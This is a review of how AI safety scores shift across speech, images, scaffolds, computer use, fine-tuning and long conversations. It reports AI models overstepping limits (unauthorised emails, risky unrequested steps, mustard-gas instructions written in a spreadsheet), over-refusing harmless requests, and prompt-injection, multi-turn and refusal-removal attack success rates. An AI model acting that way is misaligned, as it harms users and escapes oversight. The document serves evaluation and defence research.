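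Pan and colleagues checked directly whether the tested model understood each input. They asked it a harmless question about what it saw or heard, and five language models compared its answer with the original text. The researchers counted refusals and harmful answers only for inputs the model had understood. This makes the comparison fairer, but the model may understand different requests in each form, so the text and speech rates can cover different sets of requests. Comparing only requests that the model understood in both forms would avoid this.

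Testers can also use matched harmless requests to help distinguish weaker safety behaviour from misunderstanding. *SpeechJBB* (2026) reports tests of nine audio models on spoken requests, some of which switched between two languages. The switching made the speech harder to understand. The models carried out 70.9% of the harmless requests in one language but 55.7% of those in two, and off-topic or confused answers rose from 4.6% to 16.7%. Misunderstanding alone would have reduced the rate of harmful answers to the harmful requests, but that rate rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. This suggests that switching languages weakened the models' safety behaviour, probably by more than the rise shows.

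Two of the models, SALMONN and Flamingo, also refused 61.8% and 35.0% of the harmless requests, respectively, even when the requests used a single language. A model that refuses harmless requests this often can score well on harmful ones without recognising the harm.

Results also depend on the labels graders use. *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech in several languages, adds a label for whether the answer relates to the request, which catches misunderstandings. It leaves the refusal label out of its main results because a model that gave the ideal response to a stereotype, arguing against it, would have counted as not refusing.

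Models may also recognize cues in a speaker's voice without acting on them. In *VoxSafeBench*, Qwen3-Omni correctly identified a child's voice in 90.0% of clips when asked directly, but took it into account in only 0.5% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the child's questions rose from 39.5% to 85.0% when it was told in writing that the speaker was a child. Both results suggest that the models often recognized the child's voice but did not act on it. Stating a speaker's anger in writing helped less, raising Gemini 3 Pro's rate of appropriate responses from 16.3% to only 32.0%, so better recognition of anger alone would not solve the problem.

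### No gap, or a gap the other way

Several studies found some models less safe with text than with images or speech. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), prompts designed to draw out harmful answers worked slightly better in text than in versions with images. Pixtral 12B and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were more vulnerable to text, while Qwen VL Plus was more vulnerable with images. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports that Phi-4 gave more toxic replies to speech and Qwen2 gave more to text, though the differences were small. Gemini 3 Flash refused 17.4% of the English single-message jailbreaks in *VoxSafeBench* when they were in text and 47.7% when they were in speech.

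The largest reversal comes from prompt injection. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested models on 89 documents with an embedded instruction. Models carried out the instruction in 71.0% of cases when they received the document as text and in 1.1% when they received it as page images. Because the models may have misread the images, the paper also tested text that character-recognition software had extracted from the images. The rate with this imperfect text was 41.8%, so recognition errors explain only part of the difference.

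A further test varied whether the user had permitted the action. With permission, Gemini carried out the instruction every time from both text and images, so it could evidently read the pages. GPT-5-nano followed far fewer instructions from images even with permission, and may have had trouble reading them. A low injection rate in images may result from resistance in one model and poor reading in another. The test used documents, and results may differ for the screenshots that computer-use agents read.

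In some model families, newer releases have a smaller gap between text-only prompts and prompts with images. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight model releases on adversarial prompts, with and without images. GPT-4o was more vulnerable to text alone. GPT-5 was about equally vulnerable to both, but still gave harmful answers to 26.2% of the text prompts and 27.4% of those with images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave harmful answers to 19% to 20% of both kinds. Pixtral Large still did worse on text, with harmful answers to 60% of the text prompts and 50% of those with images.

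The trend does not hold everywhere. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of harmful answers rose from 7.3% for inputs in a single medium to 11.3% for inputs combining sound, text and pictures or video. The newer Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from 6.8% to 27.5%. Tests on single media alone would make the newer model look slightly safer.

The safety gap between two models can also depend on the form of the input, so text scores alone may understate it. According to *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), GPT-5's odds of giving a harmful answer were 1.2 times those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in text and 1.7 times with images.

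### What a report should state about a voice or image score

A voice or image score can be compared with a text score only if the developer gives enough detail about the test. At a minimum, a report should state:

- How the developer made the recordings or images, including whether the voices were human or synthetic, which accents and noises they included, and how many clips the developer discarded as unclear.
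- The text that came with the recording or image. According to *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching an image that had nothing to do with the request changed how readily models refused, even when the instructions told them to ignore it.
- Whether the model received the sound itself or a transcript, and which system prompt it had. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests how often audio models refuse harmless requests, system prompts that stressed safety generally raised the refusal rate, but hardly affected MiMo-Audio.
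- Which safeguards were on, and whether blocked requests counted as refusals. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a single refusal rate can mix an input filter, the model's own refusal and an output filter. For Claude Opus 5, the provider's filter stopped 18 of 97 harmful written requests before or during the reply, so a count of written refusals would have missed them.
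- The text score on the same requests, with the same grader, and the number of requests. Without these, a reader can't separate the effect of the medium from that of a harder set of prompts.
- How often the model understood the input, and how often it refused matched harmless requests.
- How the developer counted answers that were neither harmful nor refusals. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an unsafe-response rate of 70.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 290 requests in one child's voice. That figure combines 200 unsafe answers with four failures unrelated to safety. The effect is small here, but it would be much larger for a model that often misheard.
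- How well the grader agreed with people. In *MUSE*, GPT-5.2 gave the same label as human graders for 66.4% of a sample that deliberately included many borderline cases.

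## Experiments comparing chat with tools, scaffolds and computer use

Grok 4.20 did much worse as an agent than in chat, but xAI's two tests can't show how much of that gap came from the tools. Experiments that keep the questions or the model fixed and change the setup around the model give better evidence. They suggest that chat scores only loosely predict how a model behaves as an agent, and that part of the apparent gap comes from how researchers test.

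### The same questions in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put 2,617 questions to six models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 2. The questions came from four collections:

- BBQ (800 questions) tests whether a model falls back on social stereotypes. In some questions the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the right choice is "unknown".
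- TruthfulQA (817) tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.
- XSTest and OR-Bench (500) combine 125 requests that a model should refuse with 375 that only sound harmful.
- A sycophancy set (500) asks for opinions on behalf of a user with strong views. The safe answer resists the user's view.

Each model answered in four set-ups. The baseline is a direct API call with the question and a standard system prompt. ReAct is a loop of up to five rounds in which the model writes down a thought, may call a tool and reads the result. In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer for bias, flattery and errors, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers them in separate calls ("workers") and merges the answers in a final call.

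None of these set-ups sends an email or changes a file. The ReAct tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt text, and the models used them in only about a quarter of the runs. The experiment therefore tests whether a scaffold changes a model's answers, a narrower question than whether an agent acts safely.

Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting the data, then scored 60,112 answers. For the three multiple-choice collections, a program extracted the chosen option and compared it with the key, counting unreadable answers as unsafe. Gemini 3 Flash judged the replies to the refusal questions after software had removed traces of the scaffold and the tested model's identity, so that the judge could not favour a particular set-up. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged a sample of the replies and agreed with Gemini on about 95% of them.

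The main analysis is a logistic regression that estimates how much each set-up changes the odds of a safe answer. It accounts for differences between models and between collections, and treats answers to the same question as related. Gringras decided in advance to treat a difference of less than two percentage points as no difference in practice.

On average, 75.9% of the answers were safe in direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with the multi-agent critic. Both falls are statistically significant but lie within the two-point margin. With map-reduce, 68.6% were safe, a fall of 7.3 points from direct calls (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The table shows the change for each model in percentage points.

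| Model | Safe answers, direct call | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's row leaves out the sycophancy questions because the answers turned out to come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, not the model the researchers set out to test.

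Some models changed much more than the averages. On TruthfulQA, map-reduce cut the overall share of correct answers from 83.5% to 64.2%, but DeepSeek lost 37.8 points, Opus 24.7 and GPT-5.2 23.9. On the sycophancy questions the average barely moved, but Opus resisted the user's view in 49.0% of direct calls and 32.2% under map-reduce, while Llama went from 11.0% to 29.8%. A developer could not have predicted even the direction of a model's change from the average or another model's result alone.

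A combined score can also rise while one part of it gets worse. Map-reduce raised the average on the refusal questions by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of the harmless requests under map-reduce, down from 57.1% in direct calls. But Llama refused only 83.2% of the harmful requests, down from 94.4%.

Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variation in outcomes to the scaffolding set-up and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. The 0.5% figure is weak evidence that scaffolds are harmless, because gains for one model cancel losses for another and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty. In direct calls, the share of safe answers ranged from 33.8% on sycophancy to 90.8% on BBQ. Scaffolds may matter more in other settings. Gringras cites work by Yin and colleagues on 750 tasks for agents that act in physical surroundings, which found that the agent's design affected safety more than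 the choice of model did.

### How much of the fall comes from a changed question

Map-reduce changed the questions the models were answering. Three of the four collections are multiple-choice, but each worker saw only its own sub-question. Gringras traced 150 runs and found answer options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five of the inputs to any one worker. The last call had the full question, but it had to choose an option with the help of answers from workers that mostly had not seen the options.

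To measure the effect, Gringras ran a second version of map-reduce that gave every worker the options. Five models answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table shows how many answers were safe.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
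| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The last column shows the gain from restoring the options divided by the original loss. For Opus this is (186 − 157) / (189 − 157), or 29 of 32 lost answers. Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, about 60%.

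The 60% figure is rough. With 200 questions per model, the confidence interval for GPT-5.2 alone runs from about 4% to 67%. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, which may have helped by itself. The remaining 40% is not necessarily due to less safe behaviour, since a worker that sees only a fragment of a question may be missing more than the options.

Several smaller checks also suggest that much of the fall comes from the way the scaffold handles the question:

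- *Another implementation.* LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a map-reduce chain whose workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, it lowered the score by 4 points, compared with 28 points for Gringras's version. A report that named the scaffold only as "map-reduce" would not distinguish the two.
- *Unreadable answers.* Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers were in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Leaving them out reduces Opus's fall on these questions from 14.7 to 10.7 points. In a product, such an answer might be a nuisance and do no harm.
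- *Longer reasoning.* Five models answered 200 questions, options included, with an instruction to reason first. Their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce cost them 5.5 to 30.0 points on the same items.

Instructions to a reviewer can also distort a score. In a further series, Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only the wording. A strongly worded instruction to check for bias lowered the BBQ scores of all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the loss came from questions whose passage contains the answer. On these, the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%, and such answers are wrong but not prejudiced. A similar instruction to check for misconceptions raised the TruthfulQA scores of all six models, by as much as 18.7 points for Llama.

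Some of the changes look more like a real difference in behaviour. When Opus split the sycophancy questions into sub-questions, half of the sets mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of those cases and in 46.0% of the others. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and does not claim that the mentions caused the sycophancy. If they did, a product built the same way would be more sycophantic than a test of the model alone would suggest.

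Products that split up multiple-choice questions or forms with fixed choices could lose answer options in the same way and see a similar effect to the 7.3-point fall. The figure probably overstates the damage in ordinary conversation, which has no options to lose. The direct call is also a poor stand-in for chat. In a separate comparison of matched questions, five models resisted the user's view in 33.7% of cases when they had to pick an option and in 53.3% when they could write freely. Opus rose from 42.1% to 75.0%, overtaking GPT-5.2, which rose from 57.1% to 60.0%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the written ones, which may account for some of the difference.

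Scoring methods can mislead in the same way when an agent writes long replies. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras used keyword rules to detect refusals. Compared with a model's later judgements, these rules would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Another caution is that Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Without Opus in the sample, the average fall under map-reduce is 5.6 points and still clearly significant.

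### Text and graphical interfaces in the Opus 4.6 card

The scaffolding experiment did not include computer use. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, published in February 2026, Anthropic extended its automated behavioural audit to computer use in a small pilot. In the audit, an auditor model plays a user, starting from one of several hundred scenarios. It can write the system prompt, invent tools and their results, and return to an earlier point to try another approach. A scoring model then grades each transcript. The main audit consists of about 2,400 investigations per model. It covers simulated tool use as well as plain chat, but everything happens in text.

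In the pilot, the auditor could also give the tested model an isolated desktop with a word processor, a spreadsheet program and files the auditor had prepared. Anthropic found some kinds of misuse there that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". For example, Opus 4.6 wrote in a spreadsheet detailed instructions for making mustard gas, and it worked on the accounts of what was strongly implied to be a violent gang. The older Opus 4.5 gave similar results.

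Anthropic concludes that its standard alignment training is probably less effective in graphical settings. The pilot is weak evidence for this because Anthropic describes two cases and doesn't report how many investigations it ran or how often misuse occurred. It also doesn't describe giving the same requests in text and on the desktop. Completing a half-finished spreadsheet is a different task from answering a direct question, and a model might be just as willing to complete the same table pasted into a chat. A matched comparison, like those in the studies of speech and images, could separate the effect of the desktop from that of the task.

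The same card reports a larger test of harmful tasks on a computer, with both graphical and command-line tools. Anthropic ran each of the 112 tasks twice, once with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering) and once without. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 both refused about 88% of attempts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 78%. The tasks focused on surveillance, the spread of harmful content and large-scale abuse, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that a model would refuse to put weapons instructions in a spreadsheet.

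A fix that works on one surface can also fail on another. Opus 4.6 was at times too eager in coding and on the desktop, taking risky steps without asking. In rare cases it sent unauthorised emails. Better instructions reduced some of this behaviour in coding, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly, but instructions did not reduce it on the desktop.

Gringras reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training based on human feedback did not prevent misaligned behaviour once models moved from chat to agentic settings. This fits Anthropic's explanation for its pilot, but doesn't confirm that the same thing happened to Opus 4.6.

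### The same model under attack in coding, browsing and computer use

Prompt injection results allow a more direct comparison between agent surfaces, because Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on several of them. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and no additional safeguards.

| Surface | Successful single attempts | At least one success | Attempts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.0% | 0.0% | 200 |
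| Browser | 0.29% | 2.06% | 10 |
| Computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% | 200 |

A low rate in coding would have been a poor guide to the rate in computer use. But the table does not show that the graphical interface caused the difference, because the attackers also differed. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks as it goes. For browsers, it used its own attacker, which had fewer attempts.

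Results in the computer-use test depended heavily on the attacker. Against the original attacker, Opus 4.6 without extended thinking had at least one failure in 7.14% of cases after 200 attempts. Anthropic and Gray Swan had since replaced that attacker with a stronger one because earlier models did so well against it. Against the stronger attacker, the same figure was 85.7%. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test scenarios are simple and the model can always find the planted instructions.

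In computer use, extended thinking lowered the success rate of prompt injection attacks after 200 attempts from 85.7% to 78.6%. In a Gray Swan test of general tool use, it seemed to raise the rate after 100 attempts from 14.8% to 21.7%. Anthropic had no access to that test's scenarios and could not find the reason for the increase. It saw no such increase in its other prompt injection tests, so this one may be a quirk of the benchmark.

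With extended thinking, safeguards reduced the computer-use figure from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the browser without extended thinking, the current safeguards reduced the share of scenarios with a successful attack from 2.83% to 0.77%. The previous safeguards reduced it to 0.26% but raised 15 times as many false alarms in real traffic.

For the browser figures, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model saw, since some models navigate to fewer of the pages that contain them. Otherwise, a model that never reached an attack would have seemed to resist it.

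### Agents that avoid harm because they cannot act

In most tests of agents, an agent can look safe because it fails at the task, much as a model that mishears a harmful request can look safe in a speech test. An agent that can't find the "pay" button, for example, will never make an unauthorised payment. Live tests are especially prone to this problem. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that navigation and login failures often stop an agent before it reaches the risky step.

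To avoid this problem, Tang and colleagues started their tests at the risky step. People carried out realistic tasks on Android phones in more than 130 Chinese apps, and the researchers selected 700 moments at which the next action could be safe or unsafe. In one example, the user has asked for a song and the app shows a subscription page. Asking the user before paying is safe, while tapping "subscribe" is unsafe. The model is given the instruction, the recent steps, the current screen and the rules about what it may do without asking, and it proposes the next action.

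A program compares that action with the safe and the unsafe reference. A tap, for example, matches a reference if it lands close enough to that reference's target. Actions that match neither reference, including taps on irrelevant parts of the screen and malformed commands, go into a third group.

Gemini 3.1 Pro took the safe action in 424 of the 700 cases, the unsafe one in 76 and neither in 200. Several percentages describe this result:

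- 424 / 700 = 60.6% of all cases ended in a safe action.
- 424 / (424 + 76) = 84.8% of the 500 classifiable cases, in which the model made a relevant choice, ended in a safe action.
- (424 + 200) / 700 = 89.1% of all cases ended without an unsafe action.

A test that counted only harmful actions as failures would give a score of 89.1%. The 84.8% figure is a better measure of Gemini's judgement, but it leaves out the 200 of 700 cases in which Gemini did not act. If a more capable version acted in those cases too and otherwise chose as before, its share of safe actions would be between 60.6% (if all 200 new choices were wrong) and 89.1% (if all were right). It would be 84.8% only if the model chose as well in these cases as in the others.

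Tang and colleagues tested eight models. The table uses all 700 cases, but they left out 16 cases in their main analysis because a program can't score them properly, which raises Gemini's two shares to 62.0% and 85.7%.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Neither | Safe among classifiable cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 10.9% | 28.6% | 84.8% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 57.9% | 14.7% | 27.4% | 79.7% |
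| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.6% | 8.0% | 35.4% | 87.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.4% | 24.6% | 39.0% | 59.7% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 18.6% | 9.3% | 72.1% | 66.7% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 17.0% | 28.7% | 54.3% | 37.2% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 15.6% | 34.6% | 49.9% | 31.1% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.3% | 41.6% | 48.1% | 19.8% |

AutoGLM 9B had the second-lowest rate of unsafe actions, lower than Gemini's. But it also took the safe action less than a third as often as Gemini and did nothing relevant in 72.1% of cases. If its developers improved only its ability to read screens, it could well cause harm more often.

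The third group seems to largely reflect ability. Models that scored higher on a separate test of ordinary phone tasks also took a relevant action more often at the risky moments (correlation 0.906 across the eight models). Among the classifiable cases, ordinary skill was weakly correlated with safe choices (0.239). Tang and colleagues also gave five models 200 cases without the screenshot, which made the models look safer. The average share of "neither" rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, and unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%.

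Inability doesn't fully explain the "neither" outputs, however. Looser prompt rules, which let the model act directly where the user's request already gave permission, raised Gemini's share of "neither" from 30.0% to 46.5%, although its skills had not changed. Some "neither" actions may also have been sensible. In 98 of 2,390 such cases, the model asked the user when the safe reference was a specific action on the screen. Counting all 98 as safe would raise a model's safe share by at most 4.8 points and leave the ranking unchanged. Two people independently labelled a sample of 158 outputs and agreed on 86.1% of them, so the three groups are reasonably clear but not sharply divided.

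The phone study tests single decisions in Chinese apps, not whole tasks. It doesn't test the same requests in chat, so it can't directly measure the gap between chat and phone. It does show that a small, easily overlooked change in configuration can affect results. When Tang and colleagues translated only the user's instruction into English and left the screens in Chinese, Gemini's unsafe actions rose from 7.5% to 20.5% of 200 cases, and unsafe actions also rose for three of the other four models.

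Among the 700 cases, 195 involve a harmful instruction that the agent should refuse. These come closest to a refusal test in chat, but results on them are a poor guide to results on the other cases. In the main analysis, Seed 2.0 Pro made the safe choice in about 68% of the classifiable harmful-instruction cases and about 94% of the classifiable cases in which it should have asked for confirmation. MobileAgent 3.5 made the safe choice in only about 4% of the classifiable harmful-instruction cases, but in about 70% of the classifiable cases in which an app asked for a permission it didn't need.

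## Experiments on customer fine-tuning and long conversations

Customers can also fine-tune a model on their own data, which changes its weights, or continue a conversation far longer than a typical test. In either case, the developer's published scores may no longer describe the model, even though the product's name is the same.

### What a fine-tuning service does

A customer of a fine-tuning API uploads a file of example requests, each paired with the desired reply. The developer's servers continue training a copy of the model on these examples, usually for several passes through the file, called epochs. The customer can then send requests to the copy but never receives its weights. A shop might do this to teach a model its tone and returns policy without thinking about refusals.

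*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes the log of one job that fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model, on OpenAI's service. Training took about 42 minutes. OpenAI then spent 13 minutes checking the new model against its usage policies before letting the researchers use it. The log records that the check was complete but gives no score. A run cost $17.42 on one set of examples and $37.95 on another.

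A company that hosts a model can intervene at several points. OpenAI screens the training examples customers upload for openly harmful content, checks the fine-tuned model, and may also filter its replies. The developer of an open model can't do any of this once a customer has downloaded the weights.

### Harmless data and a narrow bad habit

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. According to Fraser and colleagues, Qi's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of general questions and answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average than the originals.

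In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved on unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. A customer who tested only the model's code would miss the other misbehavior.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites earlier studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples badly damaged a model's safety. Screening the uploaded file can't prevent this because the file contains nothing harmful, so the developer or the customer has to test the fine-tuned model.

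### Measurements on open models

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on the Dolly dataset and on a sample of the Alpaca dataset. Each set had 14,624 examples and excluded questions related to safety. The researchers repeated every run five times, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and measured the share it substantially fulfilled.

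Fine-tuning raised this share substantially for both models on both sets, but the size of the rise depended on chance. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Even a single fine-tuned version of Llama was inconsistent when asked to insult Asian students, rebuking the user once and writing racist abuse another time. A developer that tested one fine-tuned model once could easily overstate or understate the damage to safety.

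To find the cause, the researchers had Llama answer the training questions itself and trained it on those answers. This reduced its safety much less than training on human-written answers. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer than the original, and by the end of training it was only slightly less safe. So the new content or format of the data seems to matter more than further training itself. If that also holds for larger models, the customers most at risk are those whose examples differ most from what the model would have written. Customers often fine-tune a model because they want such different answers.

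*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on school maths problems. The loss was substantial in both models, but smaller than after training on harmful data, where it can be nearly total. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), training on harmful data cut the probability that a model began its reply with a refusal from between 0.52 and 0.92, depending on the model, to between 0.03 and 0.07. A defence applied during training kept it between 0.34 and 0.77, which was still lower than in the models the developers released.

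### The same data on a hosted service

Fraser and colleagues also used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o-mini on the same two sets of ordinary examples. On average, the trained models fulfilled fewer unsafe requests than the original, whereas the open models fulfilled more after training. Scores again varied widely between seeds. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds protections during training or when the model replies, but customers can't see which.

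Qi and colleagues had fine-tuned an earlier OpenAI model on the same kinds of data and found more harmful answers. OpenAI may have improved its protections since then, or GPT-4o-mini may be less affected by fine-tuning. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true, so the newer result is weak evidence about any other hosted model.

There were fewer replies, but some were worse. Fraser and colleagues used a Google tool to rate the toxicity of the answers to requests for hate speech. The fine-tuned models sometimes produced abuse that the original never did, including a threat to kill someone for voting. Reporting only the refusal rate would have made this model look like an improvement.

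Partway through the testing, OpenAI warned the researchers that it had flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's questions ask for political persuasion. The researchers dropped those questions and continued with the remaining 430. Independent testers of a fine-tuning service may thus break rules that the company wrote for ordinary customers.

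Protections that withstand accidental damage may still fail against someone trying to remove a model's refusals. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) reports an attack that lowered safety scores by more than 60% on average across a group of models that included three closed ones. The paper attributes the drop to the attack because plain fine-tuning on harmless data had a different effect. The result is therefore a warning about malicious customers and is little evidence about customers who fine-tune a model for ordinary business purposes.

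Neither xAI's card for Grok 4.20 nor OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra gives results for a model after customer fine-tuning. A developer can't test every file that customers might upload, but it could train the released snapshot on a few public collections of ordinary examples. Readers would need to know the snapshot, the number of examples and epochs, and whether the usual screening was on. They would also need the rate of harmful answers to the same requests before and after training, the spread over several runs, and a measure of how bad the worst answers were. For a hosted service, the most useful addition would be the pass mark of the automatic check on customers' models and the share of those models that fail it.

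### How much of a context window a short test covers

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models have a window of a million tokens. A safety test with a 2,000-token prompt uses 0.2% of that window, and seven exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would use 0.7%. Reaching 10% would take a hundred such exchanges.

These percentages show only how far a test result must be extrapolated when someone uses a large part of the window. They don't measure risk, since most conversations probably end long before the window is full. The number of tokens is also separate from the number of turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). A user who uploads a long contract fills much of the window in one turn, while fifty short messages fill very little.

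OpenAI stated in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges. Longer conversations can fail more often for several reasons. The model may follow its safety training less closely as the text builds up, the user may learn from each refusal and adjust the next request, or the model may be as reliable as before but have had more chances to fail. A test that counts only failed conversations can't separate these causes.

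Repetition alone can make a failure much more likely, as with the repeated attacks on Astra. If a model fails independently on a share *p* of replies, the chance of at least one failure in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. In an account of how it protects users' well-being, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests involving clear risk, so *p* is 1.4%. The chance of at least one failure would be 9.4% over seven such requests and about 51% over fifty. These figures are only an illustration, because real conversations rarely contain fifty risky requests and failures tend to cluster. A failure rate per conversation means little unless the developer also reports how long the conversations were.

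Anthropic runs separate multi-turn tests because a model's behaviour can change as the user reveals more. It checks, for example, whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers sources of help without being overbearing, behaviours that a single request leaves little room for.

### Experiments that vary the number of turns

Cisco (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single-prompt and multi-turn attacks. It gave each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 1,456 multi-turn conversations in total, about 97 per model. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, reports that 2% to 65% of single-prompt attacks and 8% to 88% of multi-turn attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, at 7.89%.

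Part of this rise may come from repetition. The conversations contained 6,986 attacks, nearly five per conversation. If a single attempt succeeds 2% of the time, five independent attempts would succeed at least once in about 10% of cases, which is close to the lowest multi-turn rate in Cisco's results. This is only a rough check, because the lowest single-turn and multi-turn rates may belong to different models. With about 97 conversations per model, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

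Cisco researchers Nicholas Conley and Amy Chang conclude that single-prompt scores don't reliably predict how a model handles attacks that adapt from turn to turn. They had earlier found open-weight models two to ten times as vulnerable to attacks over several turns as to single prompts. These tests use deliberate attacks, so they don't measure how a model treats someone who talks to it for hours without attacking it.

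More turns don't always make a model less safe. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often models refuse harmful agent tasks in a single turn and in runs of many steps. The two rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points across eight models, four of which refused more often in the long runs and four less often. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, so the paper treats the comparison as only indicative. It also counted a long run as a refusal if it ended in one, so the model could have already completed some of the harmful steps.

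The contrast with Cisco's results may arise because an agent working through a fixed task faces no user who rewords the request after each refusal. Length can still affect agents in other ways. OpenAI found that its dots overstepped their authority more often after ten intervening tasks than after five.

*CompanionSafe* (2026), a benchmark for companion chatbots, could show how risk changes with dialogue length. One language model plays a user who presses for an unsafe reply, and the tested model plays the companion without being told what the test is about. The benchmark generates 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns) and compares the share that are unsafe. Because a judge labels each dialogue as a whole, this share would rise with length even if the risk per reply stayed constant. At a constant 5% risk per reply, for example, it would rise from 5% for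 one turn to 14%, 23% and 30% for the longer dialogues. Only a steeper rise would suggest that the model became more likely to reply unsafely as the dialogue went on, or that the simulated user got better at eliciting unsafe replies.

Generating very long dialogues is slow, so testers sometimes write the beginning themselves. *SimAI* (2026) tests GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with simulated vulnerable users and a long prefilled context, which is text already in the conversation when the test begins. Testers can place the same request after 2,000 or 200,000 prefilled tokens to isolate the effect of length. But the prefilled text may contain replies that the tested model would never have given. In that case, the test measures how well the model recovers from mistakes it didn't make, which may be harder or easier than avoiding its own.

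### Anthropic's paper on single-prompt tests

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting safety tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. Anthropic points out that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built.

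Anthropic argues that single-prompt tests can miss harm that escalates gradually. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan to target vulnerable people. Testing each question separately could therefore miss the problem.

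The example shows how such a failure can happen, but not how often it does. To measure that, Anthropic recommends simulated users, much like those in OpenAI's tests of Astra. A single inappropriate reply from the tested model fails the whole conversation. This rule makes sense because a scammer needs only one harmful answer. But longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, so two models can be compared only over conversations of similar length.

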